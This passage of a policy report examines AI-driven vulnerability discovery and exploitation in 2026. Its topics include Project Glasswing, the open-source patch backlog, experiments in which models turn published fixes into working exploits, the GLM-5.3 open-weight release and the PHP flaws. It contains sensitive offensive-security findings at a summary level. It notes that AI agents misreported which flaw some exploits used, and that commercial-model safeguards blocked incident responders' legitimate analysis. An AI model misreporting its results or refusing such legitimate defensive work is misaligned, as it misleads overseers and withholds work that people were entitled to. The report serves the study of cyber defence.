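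Commey weighs these effects together by comparing four policies: permanent control, a defender-first window followed by open release, immediate open release with safeguards, and immediate open release with minimal safeguards. With the baseline numbers, a window of 1.72 years does slightly better than immediate release with safeguards. Commey warns against treating that length as advice, because it is close to the model's two-year maximum. Across 2,048 other combinations of numbers, immediate release with safeguards came first in 44%, the window in 31%, permanent control in 18%, and immediate release with minimal safeguards in 7%.

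Those shares depend heavily on the ranges used. Permanent control came first in 8% of cases with narrower ranges and in 32% with wider ones. Commey chose the numbers to illustrate how the model works and did not estimate them from data. Nobody has measured how long states take to find a substitute, how long small defenders take, or how many attackers only a public release would enable. The measured lags of open-weight models don't provide these figures, because a model's release date isn't the date when a spy agency or a hospital can use it. So the model is a good guide to which facts matter, but a company can't yet use it to decide what to do.

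### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

The largest attempt so far to give defenders access first began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from the public. According to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, the model had found and exploited zero-days in every major operating system and web browser without human direction, and had chained several flaws into longer attacks.

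UK AISI tested Mythos Preview by having it attack two simulated networks. It was the first model to carry out both attacks from start to finish, though it completed the second in only three of ten attempts. AISI concluded that the model could exploit systems with weak security, and left tests against well-defended networks for later.

Anthropic gave the model to selected organisations through Project Glasswing. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* lists Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon Web Services, JPMorgan Chase and Nvidia among the first. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* calls this differential access, another name for defender-first access. The programme had about 50 partners by late May, and the Cloud Security Alliance reports that about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries joined later.

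Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from 22 May, says that the partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their software. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, including 400 of high or critical severity. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an earlier Anthropic model. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* quotes Mozilla as saying that an elite human researcher could have found any of them, though no human team could have found so many so fast. Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, believes that the number of flaws is finite and that defenders can finally find them all. In the 100-flaw example, he expects defenders to raise their chance of finding each flaw close to 1.

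Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. Anyone can read their code, and volunteers maintain many of them. Coopersmith (2026) shared the count for 22 May with a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. The latest count is for 2 November (Anthropic, 2026).

| Flaws in open-source projects | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
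| Possible flaws found by the models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Fixed, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but apparently not fixed | 1,499 | 4,458 |

By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the possible flaws and confirmed 6,009, or 94%. The confirmed total includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers may choose not to fix. Most of the reports (3,225 of 5,087) went straight to maintainers without this check, so some of those are probably false alarms.

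Between May and November, the share of reported flaws with a fix doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number without a fix tripled. Maintainers fixed 532 flaws in those roughly five months. At that pace, they would need nearly four years to clear the November backlog, even if no new reports arrived.

We can use these counts to roughly check Commey's value for μ. If reports arrived evenly and each had the same chance of a fix at any time, there would be about 0.4 fixes a year per reported flaw, compared with 2.5 deployments a year in the model. At λ = 0.95, a six-month window would then succeed about 15% of the time instead of 60%. The true fix rate is probably higher, because Anthropic misses some fixes that maintainers release without an announcement. But a defence isn't in place until users have installed the fix, and the dashboard doesn't count installations.

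### What the sceptics found

Daniel Stenberg leads development of curl, a data-transfer program that runs on billions of phones, cars and other devices. Anthropic's programme offered him access to Mythos Preview through the Linux Foundation. He signed the contract, waited for weeks and then accepted someone else's offer to run the model for him.

The resulting report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in about 176,000 lines of code. Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, writes that his security team accepted only one of them, a low-severity flaw. Three were false alarms about behaviour that curl's documentation already described, and the fifth was an ordinary bug. He saw no evidence that the model found flaws much better than earlier tools did, and concluded that the excitement about it was mainly marketing.

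Curl was an unusually hard target. Other AI tools had led to between 200 and 300 fixes in its code over the previous eight to ten months, so the easier flaws were gone. Stenberg also praised the report for describing about 20 other bugs well, with hardly any false alarms. His experience is weak evidence about what Mythos Preview would find in neglected code, but it partly supports Holley's hope, because repeated searching does seem to leave fewer flaws to find.

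Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separates finding a flaw from turning a known flaw into a working attack, two skills that the public argument had mixed together. On an index built from about 15 tests, most of which measured the ability to turn known flaws into attacks, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. Some people had thought the two models were equal, partly because they were looking at results from an early version of Mythos Preview.

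The gain in finding flaws is harder to judge. Across 21 large organisations, newly published serious flaws were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had promised up to $100 million in free use of its models, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid for as much searching. AISLE, a security start-up, says some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic publicised. Epoch AI thinks the model's advantage in searching lies more in raising fewer false alarms and judging severity better, which saves human time.

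About five months into Glasswing, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared severity ratings for flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had assessed. Claude had rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers had rated only 51.3% that way. Maintainers had already patched 18 of the flaws before Anthropic reported them. Garrity also found that Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 fixes, while its detailed ledger listed 202. He works for VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, but anyone can check his arithmetic against the published ledger.

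The security writer Bruce Schneier objected in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that Anthropic was asking for trust while refusing to release details. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold them, since describing an unfixed flaw would help attackers, but that reason weakens as the fix for each flaw spreads. Some of the criticism of how Anthropic counted flaws seems to have been right. Anthropic explains in *About this dashboard* that three totals fell in November because many of the flaws it had reported turned out to be duplicates of its other findings.

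These critics show that the number of flaws reported is a poor measure of how much safer anyone is, but none of them shows that the flaws are imaginary.

### Why fixing lags finding

A company can search a thousand programs for flaws at once by paying for more computing. To fix a flaw, somebody has to reproduce it, check that it matters and that nobody has reported it, and write a change that doesn't break anything else. That usually takes a person who knows the code, and a small project may have only one or two such people.

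Maintainers were short of time before Glasswing because careless users of AI tools had been sending them large numbers of worthless reports. According to Anthropic, several maintainers said they were badly overstretched, and some asked the company to report flaws more slowly. Anthropic also says that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview take two weeks to patch on average. This figure is hard to reconcile with the backlog unless it covers only flaws that already have a patch.

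The usual disclosure timetable also adds some delay. By convention, the finder of a flaw keeps the details private for 90 days, or until about 45 days after a patch appears if that comes sooner. In May, most of the reported flaws were still within this period. By November, many were well past it, so the timetable can't explain most of the remaining backlog.

Organisations fix flaws much faster when they can change their own code. In three weeks, business customers of another Anthropic product used the publicly available model Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws. They had paid staff and didn't need to coordinate with strangers. Mozilla also had its own engineers ready when it received its 271 findings. Using a single deployment rate for all defenders therefore leaves out the most important practical difference between them, which is whether they can change the code themselves.

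In July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearing house that checks vulnerabilities found with AI's help, ranks them and passes them to the government bodies and infrastructure operators that need them. According to Commey, Gold Eagle had begun receiving reports, but the announcement included no figures on how quickly anyone fixed the vulnerabilities.

### The patch gap

A visible fix can reveal the flaw it corrects, because attackers can compare the old code with the new. They can then exploit the flaw on computers that don't have the fix yet. The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming visible and its installation.

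Working backwards from a fix to an exploit used to take scarce experts days or weeks. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) tests how much AI has shortened this work. An N-day is a publicly known flaw that some users have not yet patched.

The experiment began with 18 security fixes to the part of Firefox that runs web programs. Firefox's source code is public, so the fixes were visible for a median of 19 days before Mozilla released them to ordinary users. Each AI model received the changed code and copies of the program from before and after the fix, but had no internet access or private notes about the flaw.

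Mythos Preview triggered crashes with 14 of the 18 flaws, the first in about 12 minutes. It turned eight of them into exploits that ran the attacker's code, the first in just under an hour and all eight within about 12 hours. Opus 4.8, a publicly available model tested with its safeguards switched off, produced 11 crashes and two exploits.

Even someone who installs every Firefox update on the day it appears can face a period of exposure they cannot prevent. If an attacker builds an exploit in half a day and the release comes after 19 days, that period lasts 18 and a half days. Mozilla has since moved its small updates from a monthly to a roughly weekly schedule. If every fix went into the next update, the wait would be at most about seven days.

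The second test used 21 flaws in the core of Windows. Its source code is secret, so the models had to work from the finished program, which is harder. Mythos Preview crashed the system through 18 of the flaws within six hours, for about $2,200. It also built eight exploits that gave an ordinary user complete control of the machine, at about $2,000 each. Microsoft's Autopatch service typically takes seven days to offer an update to 90% of the computers it manages, and it forces a restart only on day 11.

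These are laboratory results. The Firefox test covered only the engine that runs web programs, and an attack on the whole browser would normally need another flaw to escape the browser's outer protections. The Windows flaws help only someone who can already run a program on the computer. A criminal also has to choose targets, reach them and avoid detection. Anthropic was also testing its own product, so independent replication would be valuable. Still, the results agree with Epoch AI's finding that the model's clear lead is in building exploits.

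### Organisations that patch late

Many organisations can't install a fix within a week. Factory controllers, medical devices and internet-connected appliances often have to wait for a planned shutdown or for the manufacturer to approve new software, and some run services that can't be interrupted. It can also be sensible to install updates in stages, which limits the damage if one is faulty. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers.

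Xiao and colleagues point out that N-days have historically done most of their harm to systems that are patched late. WannaCry is an example. If attackers can now develop exploits in hours, late patchers lose the protection they had when development took longer.

For these organisations, a defender-first programme can make things worse for a while. Suppose it finds and fixes 100 flaws in software that a hospital uses, and the hospital needs six months to install the fixes. If attackers can turn 40 of the published fixes into exploits, the hospital is exposed to 40 flaws for most of that time. Without the programme, attackers might have found only about six of the flaws in a year, if they searched no better than the people in the RAND study of secret exploits. But if attackers are about to get a search tool that would find 80 of the 100, the hospital is better off with the fixes. The programme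 therefore makes sense for late patchers only if the lead is expected to end soon.

A late patcher can also use the buffer to take precautions that don't depend on a particular fix. It can cut unnecessary connections between its machines and the internet, require a second proof of identity at login, and keep records that can reveal an intruder. AISI and Anthropic recommend basic precautions of this kind. Software developers can reduce the number of fixes needed in future by rewriting important programs in languages such as Rust, which rule out many common memory errors. Such rewriting takes far longer than any buffer has lasted so far.

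### The case for wider access

People who argue for wider access start with the defenders that a selected group leaves out. Large companies got Mythos Preview first, while Stenberg, whose program nearly all of them use, never got to run it himself. Commey argues that extra copies of the same few defenders are a poor substitute for independent maintainers, who protect code, languages and places that a central team wouldn't reach.

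Safeguards can also block defenders. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Its staff tried to use leading commercial models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the records contained real attack commands. The staff completed the analysis with the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on their own computers.

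A company that restricts its own product also gives reason for suspicion, because the restriction protects its subscription income and its control over users whether or not it makes anyone safer. Commey adds that companies can have selfish reasons to release too much, such as undercutting a competitor while other people are harmed by misuse.

Defenders without access still benefit from the fixes. When Google or Mozilla repairs a browser, everyone who updates it is safer. More access would also mean more reports, and the shortage is of people to deal with them. This argument is convincing for widely used software whose owner has engineers to spare, but such fixes don't help a company with its own private code or a team in the middle of an attack. Hugging Face itself recommended keeping safeguards on commercial models and having a tested model ready on one's own machines. Another possibility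 is an emergency mode for identified responders, with full records of what they do. Anthropic already lets some verified security professionals use its models without certain safeguards.

### The case for restriction

Anthropic argued in May that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of a model like Mythos Preview. A public release would have made it much cheaper and easier for almost anyone to exploit flawed software. This fits the part of Commey's model in which petty criminals gain the most from a release because they have no other way to get the capability. An open-weight release would also be irreversible.

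Epoch AI's review strengthens this case. If older public models already find many of the same flaws as Mythos Preview, most defenders lose little ability to find flaws by not having it. They mainly lack its skill at building exploits. Defenders do use that skill, because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real, but attackers need it more.

One reply is that withholding a model does not weaken an adversary that already has an equivalent one. Commey shows that in this case it deprives defenders of a tool, so only the misuse it prevents among everyone else can justify it. Another reply is that the benefit is temporary. Anthropic itself expected other companies to build models as capable as Mythos Preview soon, and the best open-weight models were only months behind on hacking. Toner accepts such delays because they give defenders time to act, but she rejects permanent control because a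 policy that relies on keeping the capability scarce has to become more intrusive every year.

On the evidence from Glasswing, a short restriction was reasonable, because a public release in April would have given attackers a powerful exploit builder while nearly all the flaws were still unfixed. The November backlog shows how little of the open-source work was finished in the extra months. Commey suggests tying a defender-first window to results, such as tested patches and protected systems, rather than to a date. A company that did so would have to publish how many users had installed each fix, a number the Glasswing dashboard doesn't include.

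## What happened when AI hacking capability spread in 2026

Selected defenders had Mythos Preview for a little under five months before anyone could download a model that built exploits about as well. Z.ai announced that model, GLM-5.3, on 14 August 2026. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company said GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it strengthened its safety controls. Z.ai released the weights at the end of the month.

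The following months allow only a rough check of the earlier models, because closed AI models kept improving and defenders kept fixing flaws while GLM-5.3 spread.

### How close GLM-5.3 came to Mythos Preview

*Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports the direct comparison, made by Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and restricts access to its own hacking models. On ExploitBench, a test that uses flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web programs, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. Chance alone could easily produce that difference. On another test, which Anthropic wrote, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4 of 100 tasks. GLM-5.2 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had solved none of those.

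Both companies had a motive to overstate GLM-5.3's abilities, Anthropic to make a rival's open model look dangerous and Z.ai to make its own model look capable. Although GLM-5.3 had roughly matched Anthropic's April model on one important test, Z.ai's own figures put it well behind Mythos 5, a newer Anthropic model. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* gives GLM-5.3's ExploitBench score as 54.4%, against 78.0% for Mythos 5. These scores presumably include credit for partial progress. In a six-hour test on ExploitGym, another set of attack tasks, GLM-5.3 completed 130 tasks and Mythos 5 completed 247.

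Outside testers also found a gap. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once in tests by Irregular, an AI security company. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate test with somewhat different scenarios. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which includes CAISI, estimated that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind the leading American systems, compared with the six to seven months that Barry found.

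In about 80% of the successful flaw-finding runs that Irregular examined, the model had partly relied on code it remembered from training, according to Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests*. The model may therefore have recalled some flaws instead of discovering them. But recall can't explain all of its results, because in Anthropic's tests it also found previously unknown flaws in a browser and in wireless and graphics drivers.

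AISI warned in July that the lag it had measured, four to seven months, might not apply to a jump as large as Mythos Preview's. But an open model made the same jump on ExploitBench with a lag within that range.

### The PHP flaws

About 70% of websites whose server language is known use the programming language PHP. In October its developers fixed two flaws that could let an attacker run code on a server by sending it web requests. They had known about the underlying problem for two years without treating it as urgent, according to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026). The project had one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors.

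Researchers at the security company Calif built working exploits in early August. The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*, which draws on reporting by WIRED and the *Guardian*, says they relied partly on their own expertise and partly on AI tools from an OpenAI programme for defenders. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, a closed model, before Z.ai released GLM-5.3. OpenAI and the security company Wiz later found the same flaws independently.

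Dan Lorenc, whose company supplies secure versions of open-source software, also found them, but he had heard on Friday 16 October that a PHP problem was coming. That night his company's system found it, using a leading model and little more than an instruction to look for bad vulnerabilities in PHP. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces Lorenc's account on the site thezvi (2026).

At least three teams, not counting Lorenc's, found the PHP flaws within about 11 weeks. That is much faster rediscovery than in the RAND study, where outsiders had found fewer than 1% of a typical stockpile of secret flaws after 90 days. One famous case is weak evidence about the average, but it fits the expectation that searchers with similar tools will find the same flaws.

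Somebody outside these teams also had an exploit before the fix. The security company Hacktron reports that Amazon's decoy servers recorded an attempt to use the flaws on 17 October, four days before disclosure. Amazon does not know how the attacker got the details. They could have leaked as more people learned about the flaws, or the attacker could have found the flaws independently.

The PHP project planned to publish its fixes at 14:00 UTC on 21 October, but word got out more than six hours early. Lorenc apologised for deciding to ship fixed software ahead of time. The US National Security Agency advised anyone who could not update immediately to take their systems offline. The Internet Archive went offline briefly, and Britain disconnected 32 government services, largely as a precaution. The internet company Cloudflare had given its customers some protection about nine hours before the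 public disclosure. It saw tens of thousands of attempted attacks in the first 45 minutes after the disclosure and millions by the next day.

The best-documented damage was to 24 firewalls made by Palo Alto Networks, whose management pages run on PHP. Dream Research, a security group, reported on 26 October that attackers had combined the PHP flaws with one in Linux to take full control of the firewalls. Two of them belonged to an organisation affiliated with the US government. Dream Research found signs of AI-assisted tools on the attackers' server but no direct evidence that AI had written the exploit. Palo Alto's researchers confirmed the result.

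Wiz saw no complete, successful attack on PHP in its data. Careful intruders leave few traces, so the true number of victims is probably higher than the number publicly known. But nobody has shown damage close to the scale of the attempts.

The patching was fast by past standards but incomplete. Wiz found that the number of exposed machines fell by about 67% in the first week, but nearly half of the affected organisations still had at least one. Many websites also ran versions of PHP that its developers no longer supported, with estimates ranging from 46% of sites that reveal their version to 73% of all installations. The developers did issue limited fixes for some of the older versions.

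### Flaws found, attacks attempted and harm done

The PHP fixes came out in the same week as news of serious flaws in several other widely used programs. The table is based on Hacktron's account from the end of October.

| Software | Fix available | First known attempt | Known harm by the end of October |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHP | 21 October | 17 October | 24 firewalls taken over |
| Plex (home media server) | Early August | 17 October | Attackers installed currency-mining and proxy software; number of victims unknown |
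| Brotli (decompression software) | 21 October | By 26 October | Few public details |
| GitLab (code storage), first flaw | 12 October | By 20 October | None confirmed |
| GitLab, second flaw | 21 October | None reported | None reported |

An attempted attack may do no harm. The security firm ELLIO recorded an attacker trying to exploit the Brotli flaw, replayed the attack 50 times in its lab, and saw the last stage fail every time. Attackers succeeded against Plex, although the fix had been available for more than two months. A researcher published the details on 16 October, and attacks began about a day later on home and small-office machines that nobody had updated.

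An attack can create a lot of work for defenders even if it fails. Alpine Linux, which makes an operating system, had installed the wrong GitLab update before an attacker targeted it. It found no evidence that the attacker got in but could not rule out a break-in, so it rebuilt the server, reset every password and replaced its secret keys.

Google's Threat Intelligence Group found that monthly disclosures of security flaws had more than doubled since January, and that the number of flaws under attack had risen similarly, according to ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel*. Microsoft issued its largest update ever, for more than 1,400 flaws. The rise in disclosures may only mean that defenders are searching harder. The rise in exploited flaws is more worrying, though part of it may come from attackers using flaws that defenders have just published.

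Some of October's worst incidents had no known connection to these flaws. On 11 and 12 October, attackers changed the settings of refrigerators in about 700 French shops, which spoiled food and led to about 20 fires. Excélsior's *Octubre dispara 23% los ciberataques de ransomware* (2026) reports that French authorities later blamed a cyber unit linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Nobody has publicly confirmed that the attackers used AI. In Denmark, intruders used a private company's legitimate login to look up about 8.8 million population records.

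The evidence that attackers used AI is better for other attacks. The Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, cites a Reuters report that a criminal had used AI agents to break into more than 100 companies without human direction. It also cites Microsoft's description of a similar campaign against hundreds of organisations. The Center's summaries don't identify the model used in either case, so they don't establish whether the attackers needed open weights.

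### 948 flaws in the Linux kernel

In mid-October OpenAI searched the Linux kernel for security flaws. The kernel is the core of the operating system that runs Android phones and most cloud computers. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) describes the process. One group of AI agents picked out the 7% of the code that ordinary users can reach and that matters for security. A second group found 2,308 possible flaws in it within 12 hours. Other agents reproduced 1,724 of these on test machines and tried to build exploits for the most promising. They built working exploits for 948 separate flaws, each of which would give an ordinary user complete control of the computer.

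The search cost about $1.2 million, or roughly $1,280 per flaw. An attacker must already be able to run a program on the machine to use any of these flaws. The attackers who took over the firewalls therefore had to combine two flaws, one in PHP to get in and one in Linux to take control.

TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* described OpenAI's report as reading partly like marketing for a model the company had not yet released. The agents' own claims also needed checking, because 20 of the 200 successful exploits they reported in an early run had used a different flaw from the one assigned. OpenAI then added an independent check, and its researchers reviewed each exploit and patch before sending it to the kernel's developers.

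When OpenAI finished its analysis ten days later, developers had fixed 61 of the 948 flaws and prepared patches for 43 more, and people were publicly discussing another 299. Others may have found up to 403 of the flaws, or 43%. The share is lower if OpenAI's own reports prompted some of those discussions.

In the earlier example of 100 flaws, this overlap is an estimate of the share that the other searchers find. If attackers and defenders each find 43% of the flaws independently, attackers can use the 57% of their 43 flaws that defenders miss, or about 25, which is almost exactly the worst point in the model. This estimate is very rough, because both sides find the easy flaws first, so the overlap makes them look more thorough than they are. But it suggests that the kernel was still far from the stage at which better searching by both sides leaves attackers with few usable flaws.

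One encouraging sign came from Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, who wrote on 8 November that fixes were arriving faster than new reports, "and that sounds lovely if true". The Linux kernel has many paid engineers, unlike most of the volunteer projects in Anthropic's backlog.

### What the open models could not do

Frontier models found the PHP flaws, but once the details were public, an attacker with an open model might have been able to use them. Hacktron's *Which Models Can Exploit PHP2Shell?* tests this by giving five models the same working exploit. Each had to adapt it to a different server, which the model could reach only through web requests.

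| Model | Access | Result | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Closed | Succeeded | 3 h 28 min | $100 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | Succeeded | 6 h 10 min | $131 |
| GLM-5.3 | Open-weight | Worked only on a local copy | Over 20 h | $26 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open-weight | Failed at the first step | Over 18 h | $120 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Open-weight | Failed at the first step | Over 20 h | $4 |

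The task was hard because memory is arranged differently across PHP versions and servers, and an attacker who can't see inside the target has to work out the arrangement from the server's replies. Hacktron suggests this difficulty may have helped prevent mass attacks, since OpenAI and Anthropic vet and monitor the people who use their strongest hacking models, while most attackers have only open models.

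Hacktron's other explanation is that breaking into a computer is easier than making money from it without going to prison. Stolen source code is hard to sell, for example. Both explanations could be true, and testing models can't distinguish between them.

These results are for one server and apparently one run per model, and Hacktron sells AI security testing, so an independent replication would be useful. Another Hacktron study, *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up* by Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini, tested how well eight models could find 15 flaws in a small web application. On this easier task the gap was much smaller, and the open models trailed the best closed ones only narrowly. The limits of open models therefore give little protection to an organisation whose website has ordinary flaws.

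### Firefox and the patch gap

GLM-5.3 did much better against Firefox in Epoch AI's study *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026). The model received the security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users, and had up to 48 hours to build a web page that could steal a file from anyone who visited it.

The model succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Its fastest attempt took 12 hours, and the computing for each version cost about $1,000. Even with weekly updates, users could be exposed to such an attack for five or six days if a fix waits seven days for release.

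GLM-5.3 also got past the browser's outer protections, which Anthropic's earlier Firefox experiment had not covered. On the most recent versions, it combined a flaw from the published fixes with an undisclosed one. Epoch AI reported the undisclosed flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October, so the attack should now be harder to repeat.

The $1,000 figure leaves out preparation. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox research, including building a realistic test environment. It spent about as much on Chrome and failed to break in, but it doesn't regard this as strong evidence that a better-directed or newer open model would fail. It also makes no claim about the overall balance between attack and defence.

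GLM-5.3 failed against PHP even though it had a working exploit, but succeeded against Firefox without being given one. This is probably because Firefox users mostly run identical copies of the program, so the model could test its attack offline as often as it needed to. It also succeeded on a local copy of PHP, but the remote server was different. If this explanation is right, open models are a greater danger to mass-produced software with slow updates than to servers with unusual set-ups.

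### Whether ransomware attacks increased

Ransomware gangs publish victims' names to pressure them to pay, and several security firms count the names each month. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Attacks Surge 23% in October Following Record Quarter* (2026) reports that one of these firms, NCC Group, linked October's rise to attackers using AI to find flaws quickly. That link is less clear when the monthly counts are viewed over a longer period.

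| Month in 2026 | Check Point | NCC Group | Comparitech |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | 964 | – | – |
| August | 1,042 | 1,073 | – |
| September | 824 | 851 | 823 |
| October | 1,063 | 1,049 | 1,040 |
| November | – | – | 1,122 |

October's ransomware count looks high mainly because September's was low. *Ransomware Attacks Reach Record High for 2026* (Palmer, 2026) gives a higher NCC Group figure for August than for October, and almost all of August had passed before Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3. In Comparitech's series, November was a record month, about 8% above October.

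Claims by criminals are also poor evidence of harm. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Attacks Hit Record Monthly High in November* (2026) reported that victims had confirmed only 74 of the 1,122 attacks claimed that month at the time. More confirmations will probably follow, but gangs also list old cases, as one did in July. Help Net Security's *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (2026) cites an estimate that fewer than one in four incidents now ends in payment. A falling payment rate could lengthen the gangs' lists of victims, because they mostly name those who refuse to pay. If the share who pay falls from 28% to 24% and the number of attacks stays the same, the number who refuse rises by about 6%.

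Attacks of all kinds, by contrast, fell in October. Check Point counted an average of 2,550 a week per organisation, 9% fewer than in September but 32% more than a year earlier. @IT's *ランサムウェア被害は減るどころか過去最多 不正アクセスが相次ぐ影で1063件を記録* (2026), a Japanese report, gives these figures and also describes N0n, a gang that first appeared in September and by November had named more victims than any other. Check Point says N0n makes heavy use of commercial AI services, and a Comparitech researcher considers its growth a sign of what AI can do for criminals. If that is right, N0n's growth is evidence about AI in general, not about open weights.

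Weekly figures vary too much to show a turning point. Focused Hunts' *Last Week in Threats* (2026) reports a 25% fall in named victims in the last week of November, while Comparitech counted more than 120 new claims in just over a day at the start of December.

### Would an open-weight Mythos have been manageable?

A few weeks before the PHP disclosure, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of Mythos Preview in April. He judged that GLM-5.3 had reached the same level, and that more than a month after its release there was little public evidence of change. He expected an open release to make attacks, which were already rising, increase faster, but without a sudden jump in the danger.

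He was responding to predictions like the one the podcaster Rob Wiblin made in April, that the model would be "an actual disaster" in the hands of criminals or hostile states. Anthropic had written that the spread of such capabilities could have severe consequences. Mowshowitz had predicted chaos if attackers got the model.

By late October more people thought a crisis was beginning. Joshua Achiam, formerly of OpenAI, compared the moment to 1 March 2020, early in the Covid pandemic. OpenAI said it expected discoveries like the PHP flaws to increase sharply in the coming months. Its head, Sam Altman, no longer believed defenders could simply patch every flaw and thought they would have to change their whole approach.

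Lambert (2026) reconsidered his argument on 30 October in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* and largely stood by it, though he was nervous about it. He conceded that "fine" was a poor word for an expensive, forced change in how people maintain software, and he gave more credit to those who had predicted a period of instability but not collapse. The Firefox study had not changed his mind, because an attacker with an exploit must still get people to visit the malicious page and then profit from what it steals.

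The evidence since August supports Lambert against the strongest warnings. GLM-5.3, which is close to Mythos Preview at building exploits, has been free to download for three months, and essential services have not collapsed. But its release was a milder test than an open release of Mythos Preview would have been in April. By August, Mozilla and other large companies had fixed many of the flaws that such a model could find. Defenders also had closed models stronger than the open one, an advantage they would not have had in April.

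The difference was smaller in volunteer projects. Two months after GLM-5.3's release, Anthropic still knew of fixes for only 12% of the flaws it had reported to them. If unfixed flaws and a capable open model were enough to cause a disaster, this software was the most likely place for one. The lack of one so far is some evidence for Lambert's view, although three months is a short time and attackers may still be learning to use the model.

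### Which predictions the episode can test

Events in 2026 supported the distinction between access and effective use. Anyone could read a detailed description of the PHP flaws in late October, but few attackers seem to have used it to break in successfully. An estimate of the damage based only on when attackers got the information would have been far too high.

The models also implied that fixes would expose those who install them late, as happened in the attacks on Plex and on the firewalls. Commey warned that a head start can end before the defence is ready, and this happened to the volunteer projects. Open-weight models caught up within months, as expected, on one kind of task, but on other tasks the leaders kept their advantage by releasing better models.

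OD-scaling, the idea that growth on both sides first helps attackers and then defenders, remains untested. The doubling of disclosures shows that people are finding more flaws, but the model's prediction is about flaws that attackers know and defenders don't, which nobody can count directly. The prediction that attackers will hurry to use secret exploits before defenders find them is also hard to test. The PHP attempt on 17 October fits this prediction, but a leak would explain it equally well.

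Nobody can observe what would have happened if Anthropic had published Mythos Preview in April, or if Z.ai had kept GLM-5.3 closed. October's wave of disclosures can't settle either question either, because closed models produced much of it and some of the work began before GLM-5.3's open release.

Epoch AI's open model could break into Firefox but not Chrome, so a rise in attacks on Firefox users but not on Chrome users would be weak evidence of harm from open weights. Mozilla's fix of 27 October may already have removed much of that difference between the browsers.

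## Whether a lead in military AI would last or decide a conflict

The American atomic monopoly lasted four years. The United States leads China in AI by months, and both countries have nuclear weapons. A lead this short could decide a conflict only if AI improves so fast that a few months make a large difference, and if the leader can turn its models into usable military force in that time.

### How far ahead the United States is

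Every model at the top of Epoch AI's capabilities index since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months. These lags are measured from public release. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to account for private use before release, a figure that is its writer's personal estimate.

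Test scores give conflicting evidence on whether China is catching up with the US in AI. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), a ChinaTechNews article citing Bloomberg Intelligence, reports that the performance gap fell to 6% in June, from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned newspaper China Daily, puts the gap at about 3% in October. Later that month, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the best open-weight model, which was Chinese, had gone from 3 points behind the best closed model to 12 points behind. The company had just replaced several of its tests, and most of its index used private questions or answers for the first time.

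A small percentage gap in scores can also mean a large difference in error rates. If one model answers 98% of questions correctly and another 95%, their scores differ by about 3%, but the second model makes two and a half times as many mistakes.

### Whether export controls have lengthened the lead

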